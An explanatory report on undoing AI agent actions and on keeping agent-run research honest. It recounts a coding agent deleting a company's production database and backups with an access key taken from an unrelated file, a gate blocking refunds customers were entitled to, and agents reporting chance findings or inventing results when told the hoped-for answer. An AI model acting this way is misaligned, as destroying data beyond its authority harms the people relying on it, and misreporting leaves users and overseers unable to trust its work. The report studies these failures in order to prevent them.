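Git, the most widely used version control system, saves versions of a program's files. It restores the contents of files exactly, but only those it has been told to track. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a program make five kinds of scripted mistake and tried to recover from each. In 15 trials, Git's ordinary undo commands left a median of 73 differences, and the job could never continue properly. Adding a command that deletes untracked files let the job continue in 12 of the 15. In the other three, Git hadn't restored the files' permissions. An agent in the shop should be wary of the delete command, because the untracked files might include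 the only copies of the owner's sales exports.

A snapshot copies a whole disk or database at one moment, so it includes what version control misses. Restoring it erases every change made since. If the agent restores Monday's snapshot on Wednesday to undo a mistake made on Tuesday, it also loses the records of Tuesday's sales. Railway, a company that hosts programs and databases, also offers recovery to any chosen moment within a certain period. This preserves changes made between the last snapshot and the mistake, but still loses good changes made after the mistake.

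A snapshot can't undo a deletion if the same command deletes the snapshot. Alexey Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes how Claude Code deleted a teaching platform's database and its automatic snapshots together. Amazon, which hosted the database, found another copy and restored it 24 hours later. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside the system that the command controlled, and an automatic process restores one every night and checks that it works.

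Staged transactions delay an action's effects until a person or program has checked them. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, has the agent work on a private copy of the files and puts its outgoing messages in an outbox. Cordon compares the whole set of changes with the user's current wishes, the agent's authority and the organisation's rules, then releases or discards them. In the scripted trials, discarding the changes took about four milliseconds, left no differences from the original state, and let the job continue every time.

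Cordon also stopped all 45 harmful actions in test jobs, while adaptations of existing safeguards stopped 14. The researchers designed those jobs around the weakness Cordon addresses, so it would probably do worse on other jobs. When a person approved every risky action, jobs took about 23% longer. Cordon can't recall an email after releasing it, or control tools whose effects it can't observe.

On a four-day job, staging everything until the end would also defeat the purpose of some actions. If the agent holds its message to the staff until Thursday, nobody exports Tuesday's sales. It makes more sense to stage an hour's or a day's work at a time.

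Some jobs take too long for an agent to hold back every action. For these, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987. A saga is a series of steps, each with a prepared compensating action. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Compensation can't give people back the time they spent, and it may stop being available, as when free cancellation ends at midnight. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an undo screen that shows which steps it will restore and marks those it can't, so that users don't mistake a partial recovery for a complete one.

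Feature flags are switches that turn part of a program on or off without replacing the program. The shop's agent could put the comparison between shops behind a flag, and the owner could switch it off in seconds. Switching it off wouldn't remove records the feature had written or recall emails it had sent. The agent also has to keep the program working with the flag on and off, which adds work for as long as the flag exists. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone will test thoroughly.

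When engineers change how data is stored, they often keep the old format for a while. The agent would add fields for shop and currency, fill them in for existing sales, and have the program write both formats. It would then move each part of the program to the new fields and delete the old ones last. Until it deletes them, it can go back to the old format, but it would lose any information that format can't hold. If a shop in Calais sells a shirt for €40, the old field records only "40", so going back loses the currency, even though every command was reversible.

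### A deletion that took nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a password or key didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single command, all in nine seconds.

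The volume held both live customer data and the backups that PocketOS could reach. PocketOS's most recent usable copy elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

When asked to explain, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked. A model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't strong evidence of what caused it, but the agent clearly deleted a volume without finding out what was in it. The safety rules Crane had written for the agent didn't prevent the deletion.

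Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups. Abdelwahab, giving the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had used the API, where deletion was immediate. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum about a loss earlier that month, an employee told another customer that API deletions were permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

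The same deletion could therefore be reversible or not, depending on how someone made it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) defines an action as reversible only if the system running the agent can restore the earlier state without anyone else's help. By this standard, the PocketOS deletion was irreversible, even though the company got its data back. An agent should have treated it that way, because it couldn't have known that Railway would find a copy, and because recovering the data didn't undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

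Agents often lack the information to judge how reversible an action is. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the usual warning labels on tools don't cover how to reverse an action, who may reverse it, what compensation costs or how long it stays reversible. An agent that can't find this out should assume that a deletion is permanent.

### When other people rely on a step

A step can become hard to undo even when nothing is deleted, because other people start to rely on the result. The shop's agent can take the published weekly total offline in a minute, and on Monday, before anyone has used the total, that is all the work required. Once the accountant's spreadsheet reads the total, withdrawing it also takes two hours of the accountant's time. If ten people have connected similar spreadsheets, it takes about 20 hours of their time. The agent runs the same command in each case, and regenerating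 the program doesn't shorten the repairs.

The agent may not know who relies on its work, since anyone with the address can connect to a published interface. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer, observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whether or not anyone promised it. For example, if the interface wrongly rounds a total to whole pounds, an accountant's spreadsheet might work only with whole pounds and could break when the agent corrects the error.

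Railway had a similar difficulty with deletion. Abdelwahab says customers' automated scripts had relied on the command deleting data immediately. Railway kept the same command but delayed the actual deletion by 48 hours, so most scripts could presumably continue unchanged.

On Wednesday, the shop's agent could similarly publish the new list of totals at a second address and keep the old address returning the first shop's total in pounds until the accountant has time to switch. This takes some extra maintenance, but the spreadsheet keeps working. The worst choice would be to have the old address return the combined total for all the shops, because the spreadsheet would show no error and the accountant might file the wrong figure.

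The agent can limit reliance on an interface by restricting access to people it knows about, recording who uses it, and labeling the format as provisional. A label alone is weak protection because people forget it once their spreadsheets work.

### Refusing every step that can't be undone

An agent could refuse to take irreversible steps. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that does roughly this. Before each action that changes something, the gate looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse or compensate for the action, and scores the sequence from 0 to 1 according to its weakest step. It blocks the action if the score is below 0.8.

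Tests of the gate used six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The gate raised average scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18, but GPT-OSS-120B's score on shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to ask for.

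Even the gains may not come from judging reversibility well. In a separate test on airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full gate. These scores measure whether the agent completed its tasks, not how much harm the gate prevented, so a company might still accept a lower score to avoid rare disasters. But the losses show why an agent shouldn't treat every irreversible step as forbidden. Many tasks require an irreversible result, such as a payment or a signed contract.

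### Sorting the choices in the shop

An agent needs to know the class of a step, what undoing it would cost, and what might raise that cost later. For the five choices the shop's agent made without discussing them, the answers are roughly these:

| Choice | Class | What makes undoing it harder | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data format | Reversible | Storing sales from a second shop or currency without labels | Choose it on Monday, with both fields |
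| Module boundaries | Reversible | Writing more code that depends on them | Choose them and save each version |
| Published interface | Reversible, then compensable | Someone connecting to it | Postpone it |
| Deleted source files | Irreversible | Nothing, since the loss is immediate | Keep the files and back them up |
| Emails to staff | Compensable | Staff changing their routine | Postpone them until the owner approves |

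The agent should choose the data format and module boundaries itself, because it needs both to make progress. Asking the owner to approve module boundaries would waste their time. The agent should spend the 20 minutes it takes to add shop and currency fields to the format. On Wednesday it can still label the old sales correctly if they all came from one shop that takes only pounds. Once unlabelled sales in euros are in the same table, that may no longer be possible.

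Whether to postpone the interface depends on how much the accountant needs it. Suppose that without it, the accountant spends ten minutes a day getting the figure from the owner. Waiting three days then takes 30 minutes of the accountant's time. If there is an even chance that the format will change, and a change means two hours of repairs, publishing on Monday leads to an hour of repairs on average, so the agent should wait. If the chance of a change is below one in four, it should publish at once. It could also email the accountant the figure each day, which gives them what they need without connecting anything to the program.

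The sales files are the easiest case, because keeping them costs almost nothing. The agent should leave the originals alone and put a copy somewhere its access key can't delete files, since PocketOS lost its nearest backups along with the data. It should then open a file from the copy and compare its total with the original's. At the end of the job, it can tell the owner how much space the files use and let the owner decide whether to keep them.

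If the emails need correcting and each of the six assistants takes two minutes to read the correction, that is 12 minutes in total, much less than it might take to change the data format, even though the format is reversible. The agent should still wait to send the message, mainly because the assistants will treat it as an instruction from the owner, who hasn't seen it. The agent should write it on Tuesday morning and ask the owner for approval before closing time. If the owner doesn't reply and the till keeps its records, the staff can still export Tuesday's sales on Wednesday. If the till erases its records overnight, the agent should say so when it asks for approval.

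## Long research projects, where some options should be closed early

When the shop owner changes their mind on Wednesday, the new sales report can be just as good as if they had asked for it on Monday. But in research, if a user changes the question after seeing the results, the new answer may be weaker evidence, even if the agent makes no mistakes and the change takes no extra work. An agent on a long research project should therefore collect data that could answer several questions, but decide how to analyse the data before looking at them.

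### Data that can answer more than one question

An agent can redo an analysis in minutes, but it can't ask last month's survey participants a question it left out. Most of the option value in research therefore comes from how the agent collects and stores its data.

The agent should keep the raw data unaltered and make corrections in a copy. Suppose an agent studying reaction times deletes all responses slower than two seconds, assuming they are mistakes. If the user later becomes interested in lapses of attention, the agent will need those responses. The agent should also record more variables than the first question requires when this takes little effort, such as the time of day of each response. Asking people more questions is a bigger step, because it takes their time and may produce personal details that somebody has to protect.

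Saved intermediate results let the agent restart from the middle of a project if it also saves the settings that produced them. For experiments on AI models, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends recording the exact version of the model, the date and the full wording of every prompt, because companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. The agent should also keep its code and results, because the settings alone may not be enough to reproduce them. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that data analysis by language models differed between runs with identical settings.

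### A hundred hours of computing time

Suppose a user gives an agent 100 hours on one computer and asks which of two speech recognition methods is more accurate. The results depend partly on luck, so the agent plans to train and test each method eight times. Each run takes five hours, including half an hour of testing, for a total of 80 hours. The user may later care more about which method is cheaper to run.

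During each test, the agent could also log the trained system's running time and memory use. Suppose this adds 1% to the computing time. The table shows what the agent would have to do if the user changed the question after all 16 runs.

| What the agent kept | Extra time during the runs | Time needed to answer the new question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy scores only | None | 80 hours to repeat everything, with 20 left |
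| Accuracy scores and the trained systems | Almost none | 8 hours to repeat the tests |
| Accuracy scores and a log of time and memory | 48 minutes | None |

An agent that kept only the scores would have time for two more runs of each method. Two might be enough, since running times usually vary less than accuracy, but they would use up the remaining 20 hours. In that case, logging would save time on average if the chance of the switch were above 4%. If the agent had saved the trained systems, the chance would have to be above 10% for logging to save time on average.

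The log should record running time in seconds and memory use, not just a price, because prices change. The agent also has to keep other programs off the computer during the tests, or the times won't be comparable.

The agent could start by running each method once, which takes ten hours and gives the user some idea of both accuracy and speed. If one method is ten times slower and not noticeably more accurate, the user might change the question with 90 hours left instead of 20.

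### How extra choices produce false findings

Keeping options open starts to do harm once the agent has measured both accuracy and cost, because it can then report whichever shows a difference.

Researchers often judge a difference by its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were really none. By convention, they call a result significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less. A researcher who compares two identical methods should then get a false positive, a significant difference that isn't real, about one time in 20. But this rate holds only if the results didn't influence which test the researcher reported.

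In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how quickly the chance of a false positive rises as researchers allow themselves more small choices in collecting and analyzing data. They simulated 15,000 experiments for each situation and drew every group from the same distribution, so any significant difference was a false positive.

| What the researcher could decide after seeing the data | False positives |
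|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations to each group of 20 | 7.7% |
| Whether to take account of gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment with 20 students and used such freedoms to get a significant result (p = 0.04) that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

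An agent that logs accuracy and cost and then reports only the more striking one has roughly the freedom described in the second row. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers to list every variable they collected, report every condition they tried and decide beforehand when to stop collecting data. They don't ask researchers to measure less, so the agent can keep logging both measures as long as it reports both.

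Disclosure doesn't solve the whole problem, because a researcher can be misled after running only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when it is about health care or the military. The researcher can explain a pattern that appears only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one that appears only among women by saying that women may be more sensitive to context. Either way, the researcher runs one sensible test and has no others to disclose, but would have run a different test if the data had been different.

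Gelman and Loken write a test planned in advance as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices in the analysis. When the researcher makes those choices after seeing the data, the test becomes T(y; φ(y)). The data affect both the result and the choice of test, so the p-value no longer has its usual meaning.

### Agents with the same freedom

Recent agents also produce false findings when users let them choose the analysis. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the follow-up date and which participants to include. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

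The agents often knew that they had run many tests. Three of the four nearly always adjusted their significant results for the number of tests somewhere in their reports, but across all four, only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant results gave the adjusted figure at the start. The adjustments were also inconsistent, because each agent counted only the tests it had run. On data about fast-food jobs and the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In reruns on parts of the same data, it counted from 6 to 194 tests.

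Gunsilius and colleagues propose a better correction, which uses the fact that an agent can do the same job again. They rerun it on many random parts of the data and calculate

λ = chance of choosing this analysis when its p-value is at least as low as the reported one ÷ overall chance of choosing it

corrected p-value = λ × reported p-value

If the agent would choose the same analysis whatever the data showed, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. On the fast-food data, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of reruns where that analysis looked at least as favourable, and in 7.2% of the other reruns. That gives a λ of 1.72, which raises the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

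However, the correction can make real effects harder to detect. When Gunsilius and colleagues made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time. A free choice of analysis with the correction detected it about 50% of the time, and each result needed 240 reruns. The planned test had the advantage of measuring the right outcome. Someone who had committed to testing only an outcome the programme didn't affect would have missed the benefit, so closing options early helps most when the user already knows what they want to find out.

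An agent's conclusions seem to depend more on what users ask for than on what they believe. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents given opposing beliefs about immigration drew opposing conclusions from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this result with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the effect disappeared with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), telling agents a claim was plausible or implausible also made a modest difference compared with telling them to look for support.

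Across the four topics that Miao, Pritchard and Zou studied, each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a user could easily order a hundred and keep the one they liked. A reviewer who sees only the final report may not notice this selection, since 86% of the analyses passed an AI review for major errors.

### Closing options on purpose

Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. It deliberately closes options so that a p-value keeps its usual meaning and readers can tell whether researchers tested a hypothesis or searched the data for a result. To show how many options there are to close, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number influences a language model's estimates. The results ranged from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other.

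According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more often find no effect. One would expect this if preregistration prevents false findings, but it is weak evidence because researchers who choose to preregister may differ in other ways.

A plan can't list every choice. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 analysis choices Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work didn't fit a list drawn up to classify them, and that one of the choices that didn't fit changed the conclusion. An agent could reduce this problem by writing the complete analysis program in advance and testing it on made-up data, because it would then have to make most of the small decisions before it saw any real results.

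Gelman and Loken's deeper objection is that they could never have thought of their most important hypotheses without looking at data. Where new data are easy to get, they suggest exploring freely in one study and then preregistering a second. They describe a team that did this after finding a large effect. If the first estimate had been right, the second study would have had a better than 99% chance of confirming it, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

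Registering a prediction also makes it harder to reinterpret a surprising result. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers registered their hypotheses before the second study. They expected one agent's solution to work poorly on new data, but the core of that solution transferred best.

### Held-out data wears out

In machine learning, researchers usually set aside some data to test the finished system. The score on this held-out data is fair the first time, but becomes less fair each time someone changes the system in response to it.

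Suppose an agent makes 20 versions of a system that recognises spoken commands, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. On a test of 400 commands, a version's score will typically be off by about two percentage points through luck alone. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. An agent that reports this figure will be claiming an improvement of about four points, even though all the versions are equally accurate.

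*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) treats use of the held-out data as a budget. Its procedure, Thresholdout, compares the agent's result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training result. If they differ, it returns the held-out result with a little noise added and deducts from the budget. Once the budget is used up, it returns nothing more. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

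In practice, reusing a test has often done less damage than the theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that improvements on old, heavily used tests have mostly carried over to new ones. But in the paper's experiments, when research agents were told to maximise their score at all costs, their score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10% better than on data they hadn't used. Long unattended projects are at particular risk, since an agent can check its score thousands of times in a few days.

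Telling the agent not to look may not be enough. In one study from *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, an agent read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. The researchers concluded that experimenters should score the final result themselves, on data the agents never access.

Held-out data is also useful when the user's goals may change. If the agent sets aside part of the data and nobody looks at it, the user can later come up with a new question and still test it fairly.

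### Open questions with fixed methods

The agent can leave open which questions it will use the data to answer, but decide in advance how it would answer each one. In the speech recognition project, it would write two short plans before the main runs. The first would be to compare accuracy by the average share of words each method gets right over eight runs. The second would be to compare processing time by the typical number of seconds each method needs per minute of speech. In both plans, the agent would specify how to treat runs that crash and how large a difference matters to the user. It should also mention the ten-hour trial, since the results might have influenced the plans.

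With two independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is almost 10%. The agent can keep this below 5% by requiring a p-value of 0.025 for each test. It will then miss slightly more real differences, which is one drawback of keeping two questions open.

If the user switches from accuracy to cost before seeing any results, the agent follows the cost plan, and the answer is as good as if they had asked about cost from the start. If they switch because the accuracy results were disappointing, the agent can still follow the cost plan, but it should also report the accuracy results.

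The user might also ask something that neither plan covers, such as whether one method is better with children's voices, after noticing in the results that it seems to be. The agent should answer from the existing data and label the finding as exploratory, meaning that the question was chosen after seeing results. If the user wants to rely on the finding, the agent can write a plan and test it once on the sealed recordings.

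Gelman and Loken say that multiple comparisons matter much less when real differences are large and measurements are precise. If one method is ten times slower in every run, the user can believe the result without a preregistered test.

### Research under changing instructions

*RECODE-H* (Miao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is a natural place to look for evidence on how agents cope when users redirect a research project. The benchmark tests whether models can turn 102 methods from published papers into working code, with up to ten rounds of feedback. GPT-5 completed 29.4% of the tasks when it was told only that its code had failed and could read the error log, 45.1% when it received a brief description of each error, and 71.6% when the feedback included the correct code.

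So even brief feedback can help a research agent a lot. But another language model wrote the feedback and always steered the agent towards the same finished code. The benchmark measures how well agents correct their mistakes, not how well they follow a user who now wants something else.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) comes closer to testing a change of instructions, although it compared separate runs. The experimenters asked agents in some runs to reproduce published results, and in others to explore defensible alternatives and choose results close to the original paper's. Overall accuracy was the same or better with the second instruction. But where agents given the first instruction had correctly said they couldn't complete the work, agents given the second invented results using numbers from the paper. A user who mentions partway through which answer they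 hope for may therefore get less honest work on the parts the agent can't complete.

No experiments seem to have measured how much data and computing time are wasted when a user changes the question during a research project lasting days. The figures in the 100-hour example are invented, and real logging could take far more or far less than 1%.

Even the correction that Gunsilius and colleagues propose doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that the user wrote the instructions without seeing the data and never revised them in response to results. Researchers can rerun an agent hundreds of times to see what it would have done with different data, but they can't do that with the user. So when the user changes the question, the agent should record the date, the new question and which results the user had already seen.
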